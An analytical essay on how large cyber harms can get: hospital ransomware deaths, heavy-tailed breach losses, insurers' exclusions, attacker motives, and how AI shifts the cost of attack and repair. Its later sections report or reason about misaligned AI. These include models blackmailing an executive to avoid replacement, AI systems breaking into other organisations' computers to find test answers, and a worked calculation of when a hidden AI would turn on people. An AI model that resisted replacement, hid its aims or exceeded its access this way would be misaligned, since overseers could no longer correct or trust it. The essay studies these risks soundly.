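The best estimate comes from Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, who study health policy and economics. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), they matched a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals with claims data from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. They measured deaths among patients who were already in hospital when an attack began. Ambulances take many emergencies elsewhere during an attack, so patients who arrive then may differ from the usual ones, but the attack could not have affected who had already been admitted.

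About 3 in 100 Medicare patients normally die during a hospital stay. During ransomware attacks, this rose to about 4 in 100. From this increase, researchers estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

The range leaves out younger patients, people the hospital turned away, and patients at neighbouring hospitals that suddenly had to take in more emergencies, so the full toll is probably higher. But even ten times as many deaths over those six years would be fewer than the number of people killed on American roads in an average week.

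The harm from a cyberattack can be indirect. In 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that analyses blood samples for London hospitals, and the hospitals had to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. One patient died unexpectedly during the disruption. An NHS investigation later found that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors that contributed to the death.

### Why the largest loss is hard to predict

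Losses from cyberattacks have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events make up much of the total. Thieves stole more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*). A single $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit, which the FBI attributes to North Korea, accounted for more than two-fifths of that.

Human height does not have a heavy tail. The tallest of 10,000 people is only slightly taller than the tallest of 1,000, so a modest sample shows roughly how tall people get. With a heavy tail, every larger sample may contain something far bigger than anything seen before.

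Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette measured this for data breaches in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010). They counted how many people's records each incident exposed, and found that large breaches follow a power law. The probability that a breach exceeds a size *x* is

*P*(*X* > *x*) = (*x*₀/*x*)^α

where *x*₀ is the size at which the pattern starts, and α, the tail exponent, is about 0.7. A breach ten times as large is then only five times as rare, because 10^0.7 is about 5. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean. The average of the breaches seen so far never settles down, and tends to keep rising as larger ones arrive.

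The exponent also determines how the size of the largest breach grows with the number of breaches. The largest of *n* breaches is typically about the size that one breach in *n* exceeds. Setting *n*(*x*₀/*x*)^α equal to 1 gives this size as *x* = *x*₀*n*^(1/α). If AI made attacks ten times as common and changed nothing else about them, the largest breach would therefore typically be 10^(1/0.7), or about 27, times as large.

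Maillart and Sornette traced the exponent to the sizes of organisations. The number of organisations larger than *S* falls roughly as 1/*S*, and the largest breach an organisation can suffer grows roughly as *S*^1.3. Together these give an exponent of 1/1.3, or about 0.77, which is within the margin of error of their measurement. On this account, the tail is heavy because a few organisations hold much of the data.

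*Hype and Heavy Tails* (2015), by Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest, examined a decade of American data breaches and found that neither their size nor their frequency had grown. The huge breaches that made the news were the kind that a stable heavy-tailed distribution occasionally produces. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, described breach sizes well.

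A log-normal tail is also heavy, but it thins out faster as incidents get larger. If, for example, each standard deviation multiplies the size by 20, the typical largest incident becomes about six times bigger when the number of incidents rises from 1,000 to 10,000, and about five times bigger again when it rises to 100,000. Under the power law, it becomes 27 times bigger each time. The two curves can look almost the same within the range of past breaches, so the data may fit both without showing how large the next record will be.

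One estimate of the largest possible data breach was far too low. In *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy* (2016), Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette analysed fifteen years of breaches. They put the maximum at about 200 million records and expected that limit to grow by half within five years. But in 2013 hackers had already taken data from all 3 billion Yahoo accounts, fifteen times the estimated maximum. Yahoo did not disclose the breach until December 2016 and gave its full size only in 2017.

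A short record does support some predictions. Suppose that the past thirty years and the next ten are alike and independent. Each of the forty is equally likely to contain the worst event, so the chance that the coming decade sets a new record is 10 in 40, or 25 per cent, whatever the distribution. But how far the new record will exceed the old one depends on the distribution's tail. With an exponent of 0.7, an event that breaks the record has a one in five chance of being at least ten times as large as the old record. With the log-normal distribution above and 1,000 past incidents, the chance is about one in twenty.

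These exponents describe stolen records, and the number of records stolen is only loosely related to the money lost. NotPetya was designed to destroy data and is not known to have stolen any, while the breaches at Yahoo took $350 million off the price Verizon paid for the company. Financial losses also have a long tail. In the data KPMG used, a typical significant attack on a transport company costs about £261,000, but one in twenty costs more than £125 million, nearly 500 times as much.

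All such calculations assume that the future will resemble the past, which some officials doubt. Claims Journal reported in August 2026 that Joseph Alm of the US Department of Homeland Security expects AI to make everyone vulnerable for several years before conditions return to something more normal. If Alm is right, cyber harms in the coming years will not follow the same distribution as those of the last thirty, and even the 25 per cent figure is too low.

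### What insurers will and will not cover

Insurers lose money when they misjudge the worst case, so their contracts are some evidence of what they believe about it. They readily sell cover for ordinary breaches but have become much more careful about events that could hit many customers at once.

Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance for losses from the NotPetya cyberattack, and its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded acts of war. Courts in New Jersey ruled for Merck in 2022 and 2023, finding that the exclusion did not cover this kind of cyberattack, and Merck settled with the remaining insurers in 2024. The industry rewrote its contracts in response. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London, the largest specialist insurance market, has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

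Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, explain why insurers worry about cyber losses. A company that insures houses in many regions can expect a hurricane to hit only some of them. But cyber customers all rely on the same few operating systems and cloud providers, so spreading policies across countries and industries protects an insurer much less. Many insurers therefore exclude attacks on critical infrastructure and strictly limit how much cyber cover they sell. The industry has also asked the US government to promise to pay for losses above a certain size.

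The modelled losses are far beyond what insurers could pay. In 2023 Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published a scenario in which attackers disrupt a major payments system. They estimated that this would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, or $16 trillion in the most severe version. Insurers worldwide collect roughly $15 billion a year in cyber premiums, so the central estimate equals more than 200 years of premiums at the current rate. That estimate is also 350 times the cost of NotPetya. No attack has come close enough to that scale to test the assumptions behind it.

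However, a loss can ruin the insurance industry without ruining a society. A $3.5 trillion loss spread over five years is less than 1 per cent of world income. Insurers also exclude conventional wars, from which many countries have recovered. Their contracts therefore show that they are not confident their capital would cover cyber losses, but not that they expect a loss from which nobody could recover.

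Cyber insurers' premiums are less informative than their exclusions. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, most insurers base premiums on a company's revenue and industry because they cannot reliably judge how secure it is. Insurers have money at stake, but they have little more data than anyone else. A jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they raised prices sharply in response.

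Insurers' treatment of AI in 2026 resembles the early years of cyber insurance. Existing cyber and general liability policies cover many AI risks, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), but insurers lack the data to predict large losses, which they fear could be extremely expensive. Some have tried to limit their exposure. More than 90 per cent of insurers' AI exposure is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes AI, according to a report cited in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*. Merck's property insurers were in the same position over cyberattacks in 2017.

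A cyber policy would normally cover a break-in by a criminal using an AI tool, because it is still an ordinary intrusion. It is less clear how insurers would treat an attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models acted without human direction. They would also struggle to price that risk in advance. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites an assessment in which generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of insurability and was under strain on five more. The most basic problem is that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the promised safeguards exist.

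Several start-ups are trying to solve this problem and sell dedicated AI cover, according to a writer for LawAI who works at one of them. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the larger insurers to exclude the worst cases or cap cover for them, as they did with cyber risk, because a flaw in one widely used model could affect a large share of their customers.

No contract could cover the most extreme harms. Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible policy. It adds that nobody could sue over human extinction. An insurer can lose no more than everything it has, so it has no financial reason to distinguish a loss that would bankrupt it from one that would end civilisation. The price of insurance therefore does not reflect how likely a civilisation-ending loss is.

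## What attackers want and how that limits the damage

Cyber losses over the past thirty years have stayed survivable partly because few capable attackers wanted them to be larger. Criminals need their victims to stay in business so they can pay, and spies need the networks they monitor to keep running. Of the four bounds on cyber harm, motive depends most on the attacker being human, so it is the easiest to imagine disappearing if the attacker is an AI.

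### What a ransomware gang needs

A ransomware gang needs victims who can pay and who believe it will unlock their files if they do. Suppose a company would have to spend $2 million to rebuild its systems from scratch, but only $500,000 if it had the key to its files. A working key is then worth $1.5 million to the company. It should pay at most $1.35 million if it sees a 90 per cent chance of receiving one, and at most $600,000 if it sees a 40 per cent chance. A better reputation could therefore earn the gang an extra $750,000 from this victim alone.

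Ransomware gangs protect their reputations. Many unlock a sample file for free to prove they have the key, and some run help desks for victims who have trouble decrypting their files. NotPetya's makers, who could not unlock anything, collected only about $10,000 before word spread and victims stopped paying.

A gang also has reasons to avoid causing a national emergency. In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide attacked the operator of a major fuel pipeline on the American east coast. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, the pipeline shut down for several days and drivers rushed to fill their tanks. DarkSide announced it only wanted money and promised to check its partners' targets in future. Within days it said it had lost its servers and was closing, and the FBI later recovered much of the ransom. The same month, a gang called Conti locked the computers of Ireland's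 health service, then gave it the key for free.

Gangs show this restraint only when it helps their business. They still attack hospitals, which are under pressure to pay quickly. And a gang that plans to shut down has little reason to protect its reputation. After UnitedHealth paid the ransom for Change Healthcare, the gang's leaders disappeared with all of it, including the share they owed the partner who had carried out the break-in. The partner still had the stolen data, and a second gang used it to demand another payment.

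### Why most exploitable people escape attack

In 2011, about two billion people used the internet. In one survey, 90 per cent of respondents reused passwords across accounts, yet estimates suggested that fewer than 5 per cent of users had an account hijacked in a given year. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley asked why people with weak passwords did not suffer constant break-ins if an attacker needs only one way in.

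Their answer is that a criminal who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average. The expected profit from attacking *N* people is

(1 − *s*) × Σ *p*ᵢ*G*ᵢ − *C*(*N*)

where *p*ᵢ is the chance that person *i* falls for the attack, *G*ᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that person, *s* is the chance that a bank or other service stops the theft, and *C*(*N*) is the cost of the whole attack.

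Florêncio and Herley give the example of people who use their dog's name as a password. Suppose finding out a dog's name takes $2 of effort, one person in 100 uses it to protect a bank account, a successful theft yields $1,000, and banks stop nine thefts in ten. The attacker then spends $2 per person and earns an average of $1. One account in 100 has a password that is easy to find out, but attackers can't make money by looking for it. Careless people benefit from everyone else's caution, because each careful person lowers the attacker's average return.

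Picking out profitable victims in advance would help the attacker, but it is hard when they are rare. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* considers a criminal who needs one attack in 20 to succeed when only one person in 10,000 is worth attacking. This criminal needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. A mammogram is only about 14.5 times as likely to come back positive for a woman with breast cancer as for one without it. A sign that distinguished victims equally well would improve the criminal's odds only to about one in 700.

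Even a successful break-in is hard to turn into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to move the money into a form that nobody can take back. Herley notes that one network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners just $2.7 million. Ransomware has since solved much of this problem, because the victim makes the payment, usually in cryptocurrency, where no bank can reverse it. Gangs can also find profitable targets more easily, since a company's size is usually public.

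The protection that Florêncio and Herley describe depends on the cost of an attack. If software could find out the dog's name for 20 cents, the same scheme would make 80 cents per person. The protection also depends on the attacker wanting money. Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude attackers who act from revenge or curiosity, and the patient, well-funded groups that usually work for governments.

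### Why states hold back

Much government hacking is spying, and a spy wants the target to keep working and notice nothing. Each additional victim raises the chance of discovery. In the Sunburst attack, about 18,000 organisations installed software in which Russian intelligence had hidden a backdoor. According to the White House, the Russians then broke into only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

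Sabotage is harder to hide, and the victim may retaliate. NATO declared in 2014 that a cyberattack on one member could lead all of them to respond together, possibly with military force. A government that considers shutting down another country's power grid must weigh the risk to its own grid, economy and soldiers.

The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that no known cyberattack met all three conditions for an act of war, which he drew from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. The act must be potentially violent, intended to force an enemy to do something, and political in purpose. Cyberattacks with political aims were sabotage, espionage or subversion, which governments practised long before computers. Rid thought computers often make these activities less violent, since a saboteur can disable a machine without blowing up the building.

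Part of this argument depends on how Rid defines war. If an AI destroyed a power grid as a side effect of some other project, that would not be war by his definition, but it would harm the people who lost electricity just as much.

Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that cyber sabotage usually achieves little because an attacker who secretly exploits someone else's system has to trade off speed, intensity and control. Learning how a power station works takes months or years, reaching more machines raises the risk of discovery, and hurrying leads to mistakes. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant without causing wider destruction, took five years to develop.

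Maschmeyer tested the theory on five operations against Ukraine, all of which investigators attribute to groups backed by Russia:

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What went wrong for the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Disrupted computers for up to 20 hours | Staff restored the system from backups before election day |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Cut power to 230,000 people | Engineers switched to manual control and restored power within six hours |
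| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Blacked out part of Kyiv around midnight | The malware sent commands to the wrong addresses, and power returned in 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine | It spread out of control to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Locked computers at about 200 targets | The attackers kept it under control, but it was too small to matter |

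Only NotPetya measurably weakened Ukraine, reducing its GDP by about 0.5 per cent that year, but it did not change the country's pro-European course. It also led to American sanctions and criminal charges against six Russian intelligence officers.

Five operations against one country are a small sample, and one of them doesn't fit the theory neatly. The 2016 attack took the longest to prepare but achieved less than the one in 2015. Maschmeyer still counts it as more intense, because the malware could in theory have damaged equipment. Healey (2022) objected that the theory ignores several key factors. In reply, Maschmeyer (2022) argued that cyber operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. Russia's later conduct mostly supports this. Russia relied on troops and missiles when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Its hackers cut off some 24 million customers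 of Ukraine's largest mobile network in December 2023, but only after spending more than six months inside the company's systems.

The trilemma limits what attackers gain, which can differ greatly from what victims lose. NotPetya did so much damage because its makers lost control of it. Russia had reason to regret this because the malware hit its state oil company. An attacker with no companies, allies or citizens to protect could give up control without harming its own interests, and keep both speed and intensity.

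### Access held in reserve

Some attackers have broken into vital systems and then done almost nothing. US authorities believe the hacking group Volt Typhoon works for the Chinese government. According to CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), the group entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations and stayed in some of them for at least five years. It returned to collect updated passwords, and may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so that it wouldn't set off alarms.

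CISA and its partner agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, since its behaviour did not look like ordinary spying. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) identifies a conflict over Taiwan as the likely occasion for such disruption. China denies any involvement.

American officials have disagreed about how much of this access remains. A National Security Agency official told a conference that the group had been "not successful" at keeping its access, according to HSToday's *Volt Typhoon Was 'Not Successful' at Persisting in Critical Infrastructure, NSA Says*. But according to a government web page quoted by The Washington Times in May 2026, Chinese hackers had planted malware and access points that could "disrupt and destroy" the systems running American infrastructure.

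Private researchers also think the group is still active. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, says in The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* that there are compromised sites "we will never find". In October 2026, researchers described a hidden network of hijacked devices, which the group changed rapidly to avoid detection. The group had used it to enter hundreds of infrastructure networks, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the operation had run for three years and that the group had built the network after an American crackdown on an earlier one.

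Volt Typhoon is consistent with Maschmeyer's theory. The group gives up speed to gain intensity and control, and Maschmeyer names rivalry between nuclear powers that expect to fight, such as the United States and China, as a case where cyber operations may be worthwhile. But Volt Typhoon makes the rarity of destructive attacks so far less reassuring. The Center for AI Safety uses the term "cyberattack overhang" for when infrastructure keeps running mainly because attackers are reluctant to break it. The power grid may be safe from China this year because China's leaders see no advantage in attacking it, but they could change their minds in a day.

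AI could weaken this limit even if it always did what its users wanted. Some terrorist groups would welcome a national blackout but lack the skill to cause one. The Center for AI Safety warns that AI may give such abilities to groups that have less to fear from retaliation than governments do.

### Why a misaligned AI might not hold back

A capable misaligned AI may have no lasting use for a functioning human society. Ransomware gangs need victims who can pay and governments need taxpayers, but an AI might pursue a goal it could achieve just as well without people. For example, flawed training might produce a system that tries to solve as many mathematical problems as possible. More computers would help it and people might switch it off, but its goal wouldn't require anyone to be alive to read the solutions.

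The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would share some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. If so, an AI system could come into conflict with people because they control resources and can shut it down, even if it had no hostility towards them.

Threats may also work badly on such a system. To deter an attacker, people must be able to identify it, threaten something it values, and still carry out the threat after the attack. Prison would not deter software. An AI may want to avoid shutdown because it could then no longer pursue its goal, but if thousands of copies share that goal, shutting down one does little to stop the others from pursuing it. And if the attack is meant to take power from the people who would punish the AI, the threat works only if the AI expects to fail.

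The threat of shutdown can even provoke an attack. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. When the models learned that an executive planned to replace them, many tried to blackmail the executive, some in more than nine out of ten runs. The researchers had built the scenario to leave few other options, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. But they do show that the prospect of replacement does not reliably deter models.

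### Why it might hold back for a time

An AI that doesn't care about people may still depend on them, because if it destroyed the economy, it would soon have no working hardware. It runs on chips that only a few factories can make, in buildings that need electricity, cooling and constant repair. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 processors in 2024, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours.

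While this dependence lasts, a misaligned AI has reasons to behave like a thief or a spy. It could steal money and computing power, but it would need an economy to spend the money in. It would also gain more from staying hidden than from causing damage that led people to search for it. Its crimes could then resemble the ones that companies and governments already survive.

An AI's dependence on people offers only limited protection, however. It needs only enough of them to keep its machines running, which is far fewer than eight billion. It could do terrible harm to one country while relying on workers in another. It could also pay or threaten people into serving it. Dictators depend entirely on their subjects' labour, yet they have still taken away their subjects' power to remove them. If an AI did the same, people might survive but could no longer correct the mistake, so the loss would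 still be unrecoverable.

### How long the restraint would last

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how an AI might cooperate while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong enough to win. A simple calculation can show when such an AI would attack. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of taking control if it attacks today, and this chance rises by 10 percentage points a year as machines take over more of the work. If an attack fails, the AI is shut down permanently. Each year, developers also have a 15 per cent chance of discovering its aims or replacing it.

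If the AI waits a year, its overall chance of success rises from 20 per cent to 0.85 × 30, or 25.5 per cent, so it waits, and it does the same in each of the next three years. Once its chance of winning reaches 60 per cent, waiting another year would give it only 0.85 × 70, or 59.5 per cent, so it attacks. Its chance of getting that far undetected and then winning is about 31 per cent.

Now suppose that the AI has a 40 per cent chance each year of being discovered or replaced. Waiting a year would lower its chance of success from 20 to 18 per cent, so it attacks at once, and people defeat it four times out of five. Better detection therefore shortens the AI's restraint but makes the outcome safer, because the AI has to act while it still depends on people. The numbers are invented, and a real AI might misjudge its own strength, as NotPetya's makers misjudged how far their malware would spread.

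The calculation also assumes that the AI gains nothing from leaving people in charge. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that they would have something to lose from conflict. If peaceful trade gave an AI half of what it could get by taking control, it would need a better than even chance of winning before an attack made sense.

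Trade can continue even when one side is better at everything, because each side can specialise in what it does comparatively well. But trade between people and an AI lasts only while people's work is worth more to the AI than the land and energy they use and the danger they pose. Americans once depended on the work of horses, but as tractors and lorries replaced them, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. People have legal rights and political power that horses lacked, but these protect people only if the AI cannot override them.

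So an AI that holds back only because it depends on people would probably stop holding back once it no longer needed them, unless they had used the time to give it other reasons for restraint or to find and remove it. Good behaviour in the meantime would be weak evidence of good intentions because, as with Volt Typhoon, an intruder that is waiting can look much like one that has left.

### AIs with narrow goals

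Some misaligned AIs would not want to take control of anything. The AI systems that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 were looking for answers to tests. A system with that aim has no use for a power station, and once it has the answers it has little reason to continue. Taking over a country would be slow and risky, and would do almost nothing to help it pass.

An AI may do limited damage simply because its goal is modest. This limit does not depend on the AI needing people or fearing punishment, so it could last even as AI systems became more capable. It fails if the goal has no end point, as when a system tries to maximise a score that can always go higher.

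An attempt with a modest aim can also have large side effects. Maschmeyer recalls the Morris worm of 1988, a program intended only to map the early internet, which copied itself between machines so quickly that it caused massive disruption.

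## The cost of attack and the speed of repair

Some people have always wanted to do enormous damage through computers, but very few have had the means. Breaking into a well-defended network takes rare skill and often months of work, during which defenders may fix the flaw the attacker was relying on. AI affects this second bound on cyber harm because it can supply the skill, shorten the work, and find flaws for defenders as well as attackers.

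The best attack methods are scarce and expensive. Stuxnet took five years to develop and used four zero days, which are vulnerabilities the software's developers don't know about. In 2019 Zerodium, a company that bought zero days and resold them to governments, offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without its owner touching anything. Few criminals can pay that much, and few terrorist groups employ anyone who could find such a flaw.

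Most attackers instead rely on flaws that defenders have been slow to repair. When hackers broke into Equifax in May 2017, a patch for the flaw they used had been available for two months. The NotPetya attack came more than three months after Microsoft fixed the main Windows flaw it exploited. Even hackers linked to governments often get in through flaws that already have a patch, according to the 2026 annual report of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as described in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

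### The end of the shortage of attackers

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could overpower people by outnumbering them, even if the AIs were no cleverer. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

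A calculation with round numbers gives an estimate of that size. Suppose training takes 10^30 calculations and one copy needs 10^14 calculations a second to work at human speed. The same number of calculations used for training would then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run 300 million copies for about a year each.

The result depends a lot on how much computing power each copy needs, and current models often use a great deal because they reason at length before they act. If each copy needed 100 times as much, the same budget would run only about three million. That would still end the shortage, because only a small fraction of the world's cybersecurity workers could carry out a difficult intrusion. ISC2, an association of security professionals, estimated in 2024 that there were about 5.5 million of these workers, and most of them work in defence.

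A misaligned AI would have trouble using all this labour, however. The copies would need computers, and the developer controls the ones used to train them. Running millions of copies there without permission would be hard to hide, and running them elsewhere would require buying or stealing a huge amount of computing power. Extra copies also add little if they all search the same program, since they would mostly find the same flaws. They are more useful attacking many different targets at once. Defenders can run copies too, so Karnofsky's argument shows that skilled labour will stop being scarce, but not which side will benefit more.

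Skilled attacks have already become much cheaper. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) compared an AI system with human experts on 54 hacking puzzles. The AI's work cost $109, while the human labour would have cost $17,218. This comparison probably overstates the AI's advantage. Two-thirds of the human cost came from puzzles rated "very easy", which supposedly took people almost ten days in total, while the hardest category took them about three hours. The recorded times presumably include long periods when nobody was working. In the hardest category, the AI was slower than the humans but still about ten times cheaper. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes the system.

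The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a more realistic test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network had strong security controls and, unlike in an earlier test, no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all twelve attempts. Its median cost was $168, and its fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

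A price that low changes which attacks are worth trying. At $168 an attempt, a gang that collected Chainalysis's median ransom of $12,738 from each paying victim would break even if only one attempt in 75 led to payment. If each attempt instead took a specialist a few weeks and cost $4,000, the gang would need nearly one in three to pay. (Both calculations ignore the cost of negotiating and laundering the money.)

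Real networks are harder to attack than Zero Energy, which had no security team watching for intruders, no cloud systems and no real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, and AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop public versions of the models from helping with attacks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges.

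### How the balance shifts as both sides improve

The offence-defence balance describes how much attackers gain from a given capability or investment compared with defenders. People often express it as a fixed ratio, such as an attacker having to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, point out that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half of a border achieves little, because an invader can walk around it. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as useful.

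They apply the same idea to zero days. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found it. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, and that the two search independently. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

When attackers and defenders search only a little, they seldom find the same flaws, so an equal increase in searching gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once both search thoroughly, the defender has found almost all the flaws, and further searching leaves the attacker with fewer to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for "offensive-then-defensive".

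In a toy model with invented numbers, a system has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share *x* of them. Attackers find 100*x* flaws, and defenders miss a share 1 − *x* of those, which leaves 100*x*(1 − *x*) that attackers can use. That number is 9 when each side finds a tenth of the flaws, 25 when each finds half, and 9 again when each finds nine-tenths.

Anderson's example of the operating system with a million bugs is at the low end of this curve because his defender found only 1 per cent of them. If AI lets defenders find 90 per cent, an attacker who finds a single bug will usually find one that the defenders have already fixed.

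Garfinkel and Dafoe applied their model to automated bug-finding and concluded that its short-term effect was ambiguous. Better tools might at first help both sides find more flaws, which would help attackers. But they might also lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders. In the toy model, if each side finds 50 flaws and 40 of them are the same, attackers are left with 10 that defenders missed, instead of 25.

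They thought defenders would benefit in the long run if they could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than developers added new ones. The toy model's figures also hold only if attackers and defenders are about equally good at finding flaws. If attackers find 90 flaws in a hospital's systems and the hospital's staff find only half of all the flaws, attackers can use 45.

### Patches that do not reach every machine

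In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, a flaw counts as closed once the defender has found it. In practice, someone has to write a patch, and the owner of every affected machine has to install it. If only 60 per cent of machines receive each patch, the average number of flaws that attackers can use on a machine is 100*x*(1 − 0.6*x*).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if every machine gets the patches | Usable flaws per machine if 60% get them |
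|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | about 9 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 9 | about 41 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 |

Thorough searching eventually makes everyone safer if every machine receives each patch, but that benefit almost disappears if only 60 per cent do. At 60 per cent, the number of usable flaws peaks at about 42, when each side finds 83 per cent of the flaws, and falls only to 40 when both sides have found them all. If half of the machines or fewer received each patch, better searching would always help attackers. When both sides know every flaw, each patch would have to reach 91 per cent of machines to bring the number back down to 9.

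These averages hide large differences between victims. Unpatched machines are concentrated in organisations with old equipment and few technicians, so a large bank might have fixed almost all the usable flaws while a small water company still has most of them.

A patch can also help attackers. By comparing the old and new versions of a program, they can often identify the flaw and use it against anyone who has not yet updated. In the toy model, if attackers learn of every flaw that defenders patch, the number of usable flaws at *x* = 0.9 rises from 41 to 45. AI can compare the versions quickly, which leaves owners less time to install the update. In December 2026 the NCSC advised organisations to patch systems connected to the internet "within hours (rather than days)", as KBY Technologies reported. AI has also begun to find weaknesses in cryptographic methods, which usually take far longer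 to replace than a faulty program takes to patch.

### What happened in 2026

Developers repaired far more flaws. Early in the year, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, predicted a surge of urgent updates as AI found long-hidden flaws (The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*). The surge had come by November, when large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month.

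Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that no comparable surge in attacks had appeared by late September. In early November, experts had still not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws discovered.

This is encouraging, but there are several possible explanations. Defenders may have been faster, helped by early access to the strongest models. Criminals may not have adopted the new tools yet. Or some attacks may have gone unnoticed, as the Nevada and Volt Typhoon intrusions did at first. The lack of a surge is therefore better evidence about ransomware, which victims discover when they receive a ransom demand, than about spying or preparations for sabotage.

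The best test of whether patches can outpace attacks came in October. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites, and its developers released emergency patches on 21 October. News of the flaws leaked early, and according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the patches came out, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation.

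The defence in the PHP case worked, partly by making websites unavailable. Organisations can do this for a few days in a rare emergency. If AI finds a flaw of this size every month, the interruptions could do substantial harm even if no attacker ever gets in.

Most attacks traced to AI have been unsophisticated. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November assessment by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February to launch a widespread campaign. The attacker used AI to carry out an old kind of attack, using passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices that had no second login check. Models that broke into real organisations during security tests that summer also mostly used basic means, such as exposed passwords.

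Other cases involved more skill. GAO describes attackers who built a laboratory where AI agents tested malware against different security products and reported which versions escaped detection. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* mentions an attack on American water systems that apparently used an AI-written script. The kind of industrial equipment these systems use has long had flaws, but attackers used to need a lot of time to learn how each system worked. The time this took was one of the main obstacles for the hackers who attacked Ukraine's power grid in Maschmeyer's cases.

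None of this shows whether attackers or defenders have gained more. GAO's experts said there are no widely accepted criteria for measuring how good generative AI is at attack or defence.

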